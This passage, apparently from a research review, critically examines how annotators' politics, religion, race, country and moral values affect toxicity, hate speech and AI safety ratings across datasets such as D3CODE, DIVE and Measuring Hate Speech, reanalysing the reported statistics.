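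However, the questions about racist beliefs overlap with the posts. One post claims that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, and one question asks whether annotators agree that discrimination is no longer a problem in the United States. An annotator who agrees and doesn't find the post racist has given more or less the same opinion twice. The high correlation mainly shows that people rarely object to posts they agree with.

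The second study was closer to ordinary dataset building, with 571 posts and 173 annotators. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post, and the regression included a separate baseline for each annotator. Conservatives now rated posts in African American English as clearly more offensive and more racist, especially those containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. On the 113 anti-Black posts, politics had no significant effect, though annotators' racist beliefs still did.

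The best-known result of this work is that conservatives are more lenient towards anti-Black posts and harsher towards African American English. Each of these two findings has good support in only one of the two studies. The five anti-Black posts in the first study were mostly mild, such as a question about why there is no white history month. The second study took its anti-Black posts from a hate speech corpus and allowed slurs, which people of all political views may condemn. It also had far fewer annotators, so it could easily have missed a moderate political effect.

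The annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. In the first study, Black annotators rated anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of African American English did not differ significantly in either study.

Sap and colleagues also examined Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity classifier. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. They conclude that the classifier's scores reflect the first group's point of view. The difference was only marginally significant. A simpler explanation could be that the second group rated nearly every anti-Black post as very racist, so its ratings hardly varied and no classifier's scores could correlate strongly with them.

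### How opposite gaps cancel

When conservatives are more lenient on one kind of post and harsher on others, the overall political difference in a dataset's ratings depends on how many posts of each kind it contains. The numbers in this example are invented, but the differences are in the same directions as those Sap and colleagues report.

| Kind of post | Number of posts | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | Gap |
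|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| African American English | 4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.2 |
| Vulgar | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | +0.4 |
| All posts | 8 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 0 |

A regression with one coefficient for politics would find no effect here, even though liberals and conservatives differ on every post. With equal numbers of each, the gaps between them add 0.16 to the variance of ratings for each anti-Black post, 0.01 for each post in African American English, and 0.04 for each vulgar post, an average of 0.055 per post. If the other variance within posts is 1, politics accounts for about 5% of the disagreement, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the two anti-Black posts.

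The direction of the overall difference also depends on the mix of posts. In a dataset with one anti-Black post for every nine vulgar ones, conservatives would be harsher by 0.28. If half the posts were anti-Black and half were in African American English, liberals would be harsher by 0.3. Whether conservatives are more lenient annotators therefore depends on the posts as much as on the annotators.

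### Religion, politics and harassment in 107,620 comments

The largest study of this kind found almost no overall difference between liberals and conservatives, but a clear one between religious and non-religious people. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The same five people rated all 20 comments in a batch. That works out to about 31 ratings per person, so some people must have rated more than one batch.

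Kumar and colleagues included many comments with middling Perspective scores because annotators in a pilot had disagreed most about those. In the final data, the five annotators gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. The ratings had a variance of 3 or more on 7.5% of comments, which is a wide split on a scale from 0 to 4. For example, ratings of 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4 have a variance of 3.3.

They then estimated how each trait changes the odds that an annotator rates a comment as at least moderately toxic. The model included all the traits, so each odds ratio compares people who are alike in the other traits. The last column applies the ratio to someone who would otherwise have a 25% chance of rating a comment that way.

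| Annotator's trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 38% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 35% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 33% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 31% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 27% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 25% |
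| Independent | Liberal | 0.90 | 23% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 21% |

Religion therefore helps explain the ratings even after accounting for politics, whereas politics adds very little after accounting for religion and the other traits, at least on average across these comments. Since conservatives are more often religious, they might have appeared harsher in a model without religion. The political coefficient could also be small because opposite gaps on different kinds of comment cancel out, as in the invented example.

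Religion explains little of the variation in ratings, even though its odds ratio of 1.84 looks large. A logistic regression fixes the unexplained variance at about 3.29 on its underlying scale. Religion adds about 0.07 to this, or 2% of the total, given the number of annotators at each level of religiosity. Politics adds less than 0.1%. All the recorded traits and attitudes together leave about 86% of the disagreement unexplained, according to Hu and Collier's figures for this dataset.

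Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been targets of abuse empathise with others who might be hurt, while people who often see abuse become desensitised. Anyone who has been a target has presumably also seen toxic content, and for someone with both experiences the two effects largely cancel, giving an odds ratio of about 1.15 (1.48 × 0.78) compared with someone who has neither. Annotators answered questions about these experiences after the rating task, so having just called many comments toxic may have affected what they remembered.

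Careless annotators could also have inflated the result for religion. Someone who tends to choose high options would rate religion as very important and many comments as toxic. Kumar and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check, but we can't tell how many careless annotators remained.

The higher ratings from LGBTQ+ annotators have some support elsewhere. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that pools of African American and LGBTQ annotators rated comments differently from control pools in several cases. Traits that few datasets record may also matter. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) links patterns in hate speech ratings to age and personality factors such as extraversion and agreeableness.

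Kumar and colleagues also adjusted the score above which Perspective's output counts as toxic, first for each demographic group and then for each person. Adjusting it by group improved accuracy by 22%, and adjusting it by person improved it by 86%. A personal cutoff corrects only for how strict someone is, so annotators in the same group must differ a lot in how strict they consistently are. Some of the advantage of personal cutoffs may be due to chance, though, because a cutoff based on a few dozen ratings can fit random variation in them.

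### Predicting what the other side finds offensive

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked Democrats, Republicans and independents to say how offensive they found a comment, and then to predict how offensive people of the other two political identities would find it. They call this predicted offence vicarious offence.

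The 2,310 comments came from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 600 mentioned abortion, 600 mentioned guns, and the other 1,110 were a general sample. About 20 people judged each comment, including at least six from each political group. Weerasooriya and colleagues took the majority vote within each group and compared the votes using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

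| Judgments compared | General | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' and Republicans' own | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats' and independents' own | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents' and Republicans' own | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Democrats' own, and Republicans' prediction of them | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Democrats' own, and independents' prediction of them | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
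| Republicans' own, and Democrats' prediction of them | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Republicans' own, and independents' prediction of them | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Two predictions of Republicans, by Democrats and independents | 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Two predictions of Democrats, by Republicans and independents | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

On the general comments, Democrats and independents agreed with each other about what offends Republicans (0.49) more than either agreed with Republicans themselves (0.37 and 0.35). The two groups appear to share a stereotype of Republicans that is only partly accurate. A panel without Republicans could therefore be wrong about what offends them, and its high agreement would make the mistake hard to notice.

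Majority votes from about seven people are noisy even when politics makes no difference, so two panels of Democrats would also show most of the disagreement behind the 0.34 agreement between Democrats and Republicans. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, report that Krippendorff's alpha within the three groups was 0.18, 0.14 and 0.21 on these comments. With agreement that low, the majority votes of two seven-person panels from the same party would have a kappa of only about 0.4, assuming each panel found roughly half of the comments offensive. The alphas cover all three sets of comments, so the figure for the general set may be somewhat higher.

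The results for abortion and guns are harder to interpret. Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that disagreement worsens on sensitive issues. But a kappa near zero means that two sets of votes are unrelated. If Democrats were offended by the comments that Republicans accepted and vice versa, kappa would be strongly negative. On abortion, kappa is close to zero in every comparison that includes Democrats' judgments, whether they gave their own or predicted other people's, and ranges from 0.15 to 0.57 in comparisons without Democratic annotators. On guns, almost all the kappa values are close to zero, including those between different groups' predictions.

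The near-zero kappa values are surprising, because people who disagree about gun control should still be able to agree on which comments are plainly abusive. One possible explanation is that nearly every comment in these sets received the same majority vote, which pushes kappa towards zero even when people mostly agree. Another is an error in matching votes to comments. Until someone rules these out, the values are poor evidence of political polarisation.

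Pandita and colleagues applied the GRASP method, which compares agreement within a group with agreement across groups, to these comments and to 5,000 of the comments from Kumar and colleagues.

| Group | YouTube comments, within | YouTube comments, across | Kumar and colleagues' comments, within | Kumar and colleagues' comments, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.283 | 0.258 |
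| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.185 | 0.237 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.178 | 0.292 | 0.266 |

Two people from the same party share their party's reaction to a comment in addition to any reaction common to everyone, while people from different parties share only the common reaction. The difference between the two columns therefore roughly estimates how much of the variance comes from interactions between party and comment. It is about 3% for Democrats and independents in both datasets. For Republicans it is below zero, meaning they agreed slightly more with non-Republicans than with each other. Republicans agreed with each other more when they predicted what Democrats would find offensive than when they judged for themselves.

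Some comments could be strongly polarised even though party explains an average of 3% of the variance. For example, party could explain 30% of the variance on a tenth of the comments and none on the rest. Neither dataset has enough annotators per comment to identify the polarised comments reliably.

It is also hard to guess which comments would be included. One comment suggested that Trump's sons be sent to Iran, and 83% of both Democrats and Republicans found it offensive. Another accused "Fricking Dems" of planning to count abortions as covid deaths, and 66% of Democrats found it offensive, compared with 78% of Republicans. These percentages are unreliable because there were so few people per group, but they give no sign that annotators are offended mainly by attacks on their own party.

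### One scale for comments and annotators

If only strict annotators judge a comment, its average rating will be too high. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus deals with this by jointly estimating how hateful each comment is and how strict each annotator is. It has 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators, according to *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026). Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The comments came from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and most had only about four annotators.

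*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes how its creators combined the answers. They used a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on a common scale. In the corpus, the comment takes the place of the test-taker. For two neighbouring answers to a question, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model is

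log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ + sⱼ − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of the more hateful answer and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the less hateful one. θₙ is how hateful comment *n* is, and δᵢ is the difficulty of question *i*, which is high for genocide because few comments go that far. τₖ is the extra difficulty of moving up to answer *k*, and sⱼ is the severity of annotator *j*, in the usual sense of harshness. The corpus's own papers write −αⱼ instead of +sⱼ and call α "severity", so a "severe" annotator in those papers is less likely to rate a comment as hateful.

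Suppose a comment has a score of 1, a question has a difficulty of 0.5, and τ is 0. For an annotator of average severity (0), the log-odds are 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of choosing the more hateful of the two answers. For a lenient annotator with a severity of −1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the chance is 38%. The lenient annotator would have a 62% chance if the comment's score were 2. Comments and annotators are on the same scale, so one point of severity has the same effect as one point of hatefulness.

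The model can estimate the scores only if annotators have rated some of the same comments. Seventy reference comments, each with more than 200 annotations, put the annotators on a common scale. Once the model has estimated each annotator's severity, it can adjust a comment's score for the severity of the people who rated it.

In terms of the rating sum, this model has an item effect and annotator severity but no interaction. It assumes that a strict annotator is equally strict on comments about women, Muslims and white people. The answers of someone who is strict about only some of these groups will fit the model badly. The corpus's creators used measures of fit, among other checks, to remove annotators whose labels seemed poor. This catches people who answer at random, but it could also remove some whose views depend unusually strongly on which group a comment targets.

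### When the annotator's own group is the target

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested for such interactions by comparing how annotators judge comments that target their own racial group with how they judge comments that target another. They fitted the Rasch model separately to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, which gave each of 4,276 Black or white annotators two severity estimates. The difference between the two shows which group of comments the annotator judged more harshly.

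The median Black annotator was 0.35 points harsher on comments targeting Black people. This multiplies the odds of choosing the more hateful answer by 1.42, so a 50% chance would become 59%. The median white annotator leaned very slightly toward leniency on these comments, with an odds ratio of 0.97. Annotators varied widely within both groups.

Much of the variation within groups is probably noise. The corpus has only 7,333 annotations of comments targeting white people, an average of at most 1.7 for each of the 4,276 annotators, so one of each person's two severities is based on one or two comments. When Sachdeva and colleagues tested annotators individually, most had no significant lean. The medians are more trustworthy because they combine many people.

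Liberals, non-religious people, women and queer annotators also leaned towards comments targeting Black people more than conservatives, Christians, men and straight annotators did. The difference by ideology was smaller than the one by race but statistically more certain, presumably because the corpus has many more liberals and conservatives than Black annotators. Income and education made no significant difference. Sachdeva and colleagues checked that these leans were not simply due to Black annotators being more liberal or less religious. They did not check whether the religious difference remains among people with the same politics, so we can't tell from this result whether religion has an effect of its own.

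Another model covered eight racial categories at once. In most of them, annotators were more likely to see hate in comments targeting their own group. This effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators, but not for Latinx annotators, despite a large number of ratings. Most pairings of an annotator's group with a different target group showed no significant effect.

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) uses a similar approach on other data. It fits a separate Rasch model to the posts about each of eight social groups, so each annotator has eight severities instead of one.

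In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to test whether white annotators and annotators of colour react to different wording. They took 44,813 annotations of comments targeting people of colour, converted each comment into 62 numbers that summarise its meaning, and used these to predict its hate speech score. The text explained most of the variance. Letting its effect differ by the annotator's race explained 1.9% of what remained, or about 0.6% of the total. White annotators seemed to respond more to openly violent words, and annotators of colour to material that depends more on context, but the details changed when the researchers converted the text differently.

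Ostrowicki and Plisiecki describe the difference as small but reliable. Its reliability is doubtful because they treat all annotations as independent, even though the same comments and annotators recur. Their outcome variable may be a more serious problem. The Rasch model adjusts for differences in annotators' severity and gives each comment a single hate speech score, shared by everyone who judged it. If they used this score, the 1.9% can only reflect which comments each group of annotators happened to receive.

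In the other reanalysis from 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol measured language models on the same scale as human annotators. All nine models in their main comparison rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human annotator, and all rated comments targeting Muslims more harshly than their general severity would predict. Most rated comments targeting gay people more leniently than expected. Replacing a human panel with language models would therefore change how harshly comments are judged overall, by an amount that varies with the group targeted.

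### From offensive posts to everyday conduct

It is uncertain how much of this applies to moral judgments like those in Scruples or Social Chemistry 101. The largest political correlations come from posts that take a position on race. Few anecdotes about roommates and weddings take such a position, so political differences in moral datasets are probably limited to a minority of items, such as rules about abortion. Opinions about free speech also affect whether people call a post toxic, but they have no obvious bearing on judgments of everyday behavior, such as skipping a cousin's birthday.

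Religion and traditionalism are better candidates. In these studies they are associated with stricter ratings of toxic comments and of swearing, which is more a matter of manners than of politics. An annotator who values obedience, self-restraint and respect for elders could well be stricter about a teenager who talks back to a parent. Testing this would require a dataset of moral labels from many annotators whose religion is known, and a model that includes both item features and annotator traits, as in Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis.

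The instructions Sap and colleagues gave could also let politics influence the labels more, because they asked for annotators' own perceptions, whereas Social Chemistry 101 asked annotators to record the judgment a rule expresses.

People also side with their own group in moral judgment. Hou and colleagues found a 3.2-point lean towards posters of the same gender on r/AmItheAsshole. The lean among Black annotators in the hate speech corpus is nearly three times as large, at nine points from a starting chance of 50%. We would expect this if group membership matters more when the text attacks the group than when the poster merely belongs to it.

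## Country and moral values: D3CODE and later cross-cultural safety ratings

Nearly all the annotators in these studies of toxic posts lived in the United States. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive they found 4,554 social media comments. Earlier papers call the dataset D3. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions: the Arab countries, the Indian cultural sphere, the Sinosphere (China and its neighbours), Latin America, North America, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe.

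Each annotator rated 35 comments on a five-point scale, plus five plainly harmless ones as a check. At least three people from every region rated each comment, so every comment has at least 24 ratings. All the comments were in English, and annotators had to report that they read and wrote English well.

Afterwards the annotators filled in a moral foundations questionnaire. It comes from a psychological theory that people's moral judgments rest on a few basic concerns, which different people weigh differently. The version used here has 36 statements, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard", and gives each person a score from 1 to 5 on six foundations:

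- Care: avoiding harm to others
- Equality: equal treatment and equal outcomes
- Proportionality: rewards that match merit or contribution
- Loyalty: cooperating with one's own group
- Authority: respect for legitimate leaders and traditions
- Purity: avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination

### Large national differences, small shares of variance

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of these ratings, found that ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere. The differences remained when the model included annotators' age, gender or social status.

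Countries differed more than regions. The average was above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina, and below 0.6 in China. The Chinese group may be unusual, since more than two thirds of its members were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country. The regional differences remained after excluding the Chinese group.

Half of the annotators saw a definition of "extremely offensive" language, which mentioned profanity and insults aimed at a person or group. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among these annotators but still clear, so different understandings of "offensive" explain only part of the gap. However, the definition covered just the top of the scale.

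Yet country accounts for only 2.9% of the variance in ratings and region for another 0.7%, while differences between individuals account for 39.5%. The ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the combined 3.6% for country and region means that national averages typically lie about 0.25 from the overall average. Differences of this size are enough that a dataset labelled in Egypt can look twice as offensive as one labelled in China, even though nationality is a poor predictor of any one annotator's ratings. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that averaging over many people cancels individual differences but leaves the national ones.

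Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the disagreement about single comments each recorded annotator trait explains, after correcting for chance differences between small groups. No trait explained more than 6.2% in D3CODE, 1.7% in DICES, or 2.6% in POPQUORN, a dataset of offensiveness and politeness ratings. Overall agreement on yes/no labels was between 63% and 71% across the three datasets, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

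### Agreement within regions

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied GRASP, their comparison of agreement within and across groups, to D3CODE as well as DICES. They counted a comment as offensive if the annotator chose one of the top three points on the scale.

| Region | Within-region agreement | Cross-region agreement | Ratio | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.361 | Yes |
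| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.307 | Yes |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.222 | Yes |
| Arab countries | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.174 | Before correction only |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.152 | Before correction only |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.145 | Before correction only |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.043 | No |
| Sinosphere | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.002 | No |

The regional pattern is real, but North Americans disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with everyone else. Agreement is 0.143 between two North Americans and 0.110 between a North American and someone from another region. The ratio of these values, 1.3, makes the shared view look stronger than it is because both values are very low. If agreement with people from other regions had been 0.4, the same difference of 0.033 would have given a ratio of only 1.08.

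These results fit the variance figures quite well. An alpha near 0.1 implies that differences between comments account for about a tenth of the variance in ratings, and the other nine tenths is disagreement. Differences in overall severity between countries and regions account for about 4% of that disagreement. The gap between the two agreement columns averages about 0.02, which suggests that regional differences in reactions to particular comments account for another 2%. The total of about 6% is close to Wang and colleagues' ceiling of 6.2%. By the same calculation, differences in severity between individuals account for about 44% of the disagreement, close to the 42% in DICES.

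The low ratios for the Indian sphere and the Sinosphere may have several causes. The Sinosphere combines the very lenient Chinese annotators with others who were less lenient, which lowers agreement. Agreement within the Sinosphere also varies by age. Annotators over 50 agreed with one another at 0.137 and with outsiders at 0.061, a ratio of 2.225, while those between 30 and 50 agreed with one another at only 0.033. The result for annotators over 50 depends on few comparisons, because there were 104 of them spread over some 130 batches of comments, and only about 40 pairs would have rated the same batch.

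Language could matter too. Many of the comments concern American politics and religion, and annotators could say they didn't understand a comment. Annotators in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did this about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Americans probably didn't understand American comments less well. People reading a second language may have been more reluctant to admit confusion, or may not have noticed what they missed, and their guesses would then count as opinions. But sub-Saharan Africa has one of the highest levels of internal agreement, so this can't be the whole explanation.

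### How far moral values account for the differences

Davani and colleagues conclude that individual moral values "play a crucial role" in these differences. They tested whether each moral foundation mediates the effect of region, meaning that region is associated with the moral score, which is in turn associated with the ratings. Care and purity were significant mediators, with indirect effects of −0.034 and −0.007 on the rating scale. A single number for eight regions is hard to interpret, but both effects are small compared with the 0.39 gap between the Arab countries and Oceania.

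D3CODE then split each annotator's score into the average for their country and their own distance from that average. Annotators one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 higher, while for purity the difference was 0.05. The national averages had no significant effect, but for care this is weak evidence that no effect exists. The estimate was 0.27, larger than the individual one, and very uncertain because it depends on 21 countries.

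Care's effect of 0.14 leaves nearly all the individual differences unexplained. Even if people in the same country typically differed by a whole point on care, a high estimate for a five-point score, care would account for about 1% of the variance in ratings and 3% of the differences in individual severity, which is less than country explains.

Part of the association could also come from how people use rating scales. A person who tends to pick high numbers will agree with more moral statements and rate more comments as offensive. The harmless control comments would have removed the most extreme cases, but not people who rate everything slightly higher. Davani and colleagues found what looks like this habit when they sorted annotators into six clusters by moral profile. One cluster had agreed strongly with the statements on all six foundations, and another had agreed weakly with most of them.

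They also applied the GRASP comparison to these clusters. One had a ratio of 1.46, higher than any region's, another had 0.75, and the other four were between 0.97 and 1.05. Six of the eight regions had ratios clearly above 1 before correction, compared with one of the six moral clusters, so on this dataset region is the better way to find people who object to the same comments.

### Which comments divided the regions

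Davani and colleagues chose the comments in three ways. Half had middling toxicity scores in the original data, so people had probably disagreed about them before. Another 40% mentioned a gender, sexual or religious group, and 10% contained moral language, according to a classifier. Comments that mentioned social groups had the highest disagreement score (0.47), followed by those with middling toxicity scores (0.41) and those with moral language (0.31). Davani and colleagues conclude that mentions of social groups provoke disagreement.

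This conclusion is less secure than it seems, because the scores are standard deviations, which for yes/no labels depend only on the share of yes votes. A share of 33% gives 0.47, 21% gives 0.41 and 11% gives 0.31. The same ranking would appear if annotators simply found comments about social groups offensive more often. This problem applies whether the score is the spread of annotators' labels or the spread of the regions' majority votes, and the paper describes it both ways.

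D3CODE's examples of the comments that most divided the regions are also hard to interpret. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in the other four regions, including Western Europe, did not. Attitudes to transgender people don't obviously explain why Arab and North American annotators would agree with each other but not with Western Europeans. The split could be due to chance, since each majority can come from as few as three people. If everyone were equally likely to say yes or no, eight such panels would split four against four 27% of the time, so a search through 4,554 comments is bound to find many even splits.

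### DIVE: one country's pictures, many groups' ratings

DIVE applies a similar approach to pictures made by text-to-image systems. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) selected 1,000 pairs of prompts and images from a public contest in which people tried to get harmful pictures from harmless-looking prompts. They favoured pairs on which five annotators trained in safety policy had disagreed. Of the 1,000 pairs, 450 concern bias, 300 sexual content and 250 violence.

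The design crosses two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups, giving 30 combinations of about 20 people each. The 637 annotators lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. Each annotator rated about 50 pairs on how harmful the image was to them and how harmful other people would find it. Each pair received about 32 ratings.

| Group | Average harm to self (0–4) | Average harm to others (0–4) |
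|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latine | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

These differences are statistically clear but modest in size. A randomly chosen rating from a Black annotator is higher than one from a White annotator about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For women and men the figure is 55%. For the youngest and oldest groups it is 50.3%, which is significant only because there are so many ratings.

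The gap between Black and White annotators falls from 0.43 to 0.20 when the question is about other people rather than the annotator, and the gap between women and men falls from 0.23 to 0.09. When annotators are asked whether content "is harmful" without being told to whom, each has to choose which of these questions to answer, and some of their disagreement will come from that choice.

Agreement within groups again adds little. Among groups defined by a single trait, only Black annotators had a ratio that stayed significant after correction, at 1.12. The ratio was higher for Black members of Generation Z (1.38) and Black millennials (1.29), so pooling all ages hides some of the agreement within these younger groups.

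*Whose View of Safety?*, a later paper on DIVE, reports simulations that repeatedly drew a small panel of five ratings from one group and another five from everyone else. Of the 450 bias images, panels of Black, Latine or South Asian annotators flagged 24 to 28, or about 6%, that the others usually passed. However, each ethnic group supplied only six or seven ratings per image, and any random set of six people would differ from the rest on some images. A comparison with random groups of that size would show how much of the 6% is due to ethnicity.

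### Cultural zones in DIVE and PRISM

DIVE's annotators lived in two countries but were born in many more. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, used this range of birthplaces to study whether culture affects ratings of ordinary safety items that weren't chosen to provoke cultural disagreement. They searched for safety datasets that record demographics and some link to a country, and found only eight. One is PRISM, in which about 1,300 people from many countries talked to chatbots and rated their own conversations.

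They placed each annotator in a cultural zone based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey that arranges countries on two axes: traditional versus secular values, and survival versus self-expression values. Where possible, they used the country where the person was born or had lived longest. Their regressions had a random intercept for each annotator, and they measured how much the variance of these intercepts shrank when they added demographics or cultural zone to the model. The percentages below are therefore shares of the variance in annotator severity, which is only part of the disagreement.

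| Dataset | Demographics alone | Cultural zone alone | Zone, after demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% | none |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| D3CODE | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

In DIVE, cultural zone predicts severity only when the model omits ethnicity, age and gender (p = 0.58 when they are included). Ethnicity overlaps heavily with country of birth among people living in Britain and America, so the dataset can hardly separate the two. Cultural zone might have mattered more if the annotators had still lived in their countries of birth.

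In PRISM the extra contribution is significant but tiny, and it may not reflect a difference in judgment. Each conversation was rated only by the person who took part in it. If people in different countries raised different topics or provoked the chatbot to different degrees, their ratings would differ even if they shared the same standards. PRISM reports that topics did vary with location. Saakyan and colleagues describe culture as an important factor in both of these generic datasets, but neither dataset gives much support for an effect beyond demographics.

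Effects are clearer in data designed to compare countries. The DICES-990 result supports the suspicion that part of the apparent effect of race in Homan and colleagues' models was a difference between India and the United States. For D3CODE, the advantage over demographics is partly an artefact of the dataset not recording ethnicity.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many items a culturally narrow panel would get wrong. They divided the cultural map into four quadrants and counted any rating above the lowest as "unsafe". They called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant probably had a majority who rated it unsafe. About 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets, including 13.9% in DIVE and 10.9% in D3CODE. One was a D3CODE comment attacking the Catholic Church. All five annotators from traditional, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but none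 of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

Chance could produce much of the 10%. If culture made no difference, so that 30% of people in every quadrant would call a comment unsafe, and seven people from each quadrant rated it (roughly the average in D3CODE), the method would still flag the comment about 10% of the time. If the true share were 20% or 40%, the method would flag it 6% or 7% of the time. Saakyan and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, which reduces the flagged share to about 3%, of which chance would produce at most about 1 percentage point. The stricter figure is better evidence that culture really does polarise some items, and it suggests that they make up a few per cent of the total.

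### Values as an alternative to demographics

People of the same age, gender and country can hold very different values, so grouping annotators by values might capture differences that demographics miss. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on "canceling", the public shaming of celebrities for their conduct. They recruited 57 students, activists and researchers, mostly Italian, who completed an older version of the moral foundations questionnaire and rated how unacceptable they found 2,094 YouTube comments about six celebrities.

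Moral scores had no significant correlation with gender, age or type of participant. With 57 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed weaker ones. The results also don't extend to country, since moral scores in D3CODE differed significantly between regions. Values may be unrelated to demographics within a fairly uniform European group but still vary with them worldwide.

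Lo and colleagues sorted the annotators into two moral clusters. The smaller one, with 16 people, gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Both clusters had the same average unacceptability rating, 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, and differed only over particular celebrities. The smaller cluster was harsher about comments on Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and more lenient about comments on Andrew Tate (1.66 against 1.78). This interaction between cluster and celebrity disappears in the overall average. Differences were significant for four of the six celebrities, but the test treated all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated about 35 comments on each celebrity. One person's strong opinion of DeGeneres could therefore count about 35 times.

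Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) compare the effects of items and annotators more directly in *PluriHarms*. They asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests, and measured ten demographic traits as well as moral foundations, personal values, empathy and other psychological traits. The request's content explained 27% of the variance in ratings. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the statistical model included interactions between traits, such as education and empathy.

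Even these small figures may overstate how much the traits explain. The first model started from 13 traits, and 13 random variables would explain, on average, 13% of the differences in severity among 100 people. If severity made up a fifth of the variance, random traits would explain 2.6% of the variance, slightly more than the real ones did. The 6.9% comes from a model that picked 24 predictors from a much longer list of combinations, so chance could have inflated it more.

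None of these studies clearly shows that values predict safety labels better than demographics do. Saakyan and colleagues cite the work on D3CODE as evidence that moral values are the better predictor, but in its published figures, country explains more of the variance than care does, and regions are more cohesive than moral clusters. The strongest results for attitudes are still Sap and colleagues' findings on racist beliefs, but they measured those beliefs with questions that overlapped with the posts.

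The moral foundations questionnaire's questions about comforting people and respecting traditions are much further from deciding whether a comment about transgender athletes is offensive, and they explain far less. Values therefore seem to predict judgments well mainly when the question about values is close to the judgment. A builder could use such closely related questions to recruit a panel with opposing views on race, but they add little to the ratings as an explanation of why the panel disagrees about a post on race.

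Moral reasoning taken from annotators' own comments would be closer still. *Just a strange pic* (2025) looks for the six moral foundations in the comments that DIVE's annotators left with their ratings. But a third of the annotators left no comments, and a comment written to justify a rating can't be treated as an independent cause of it.

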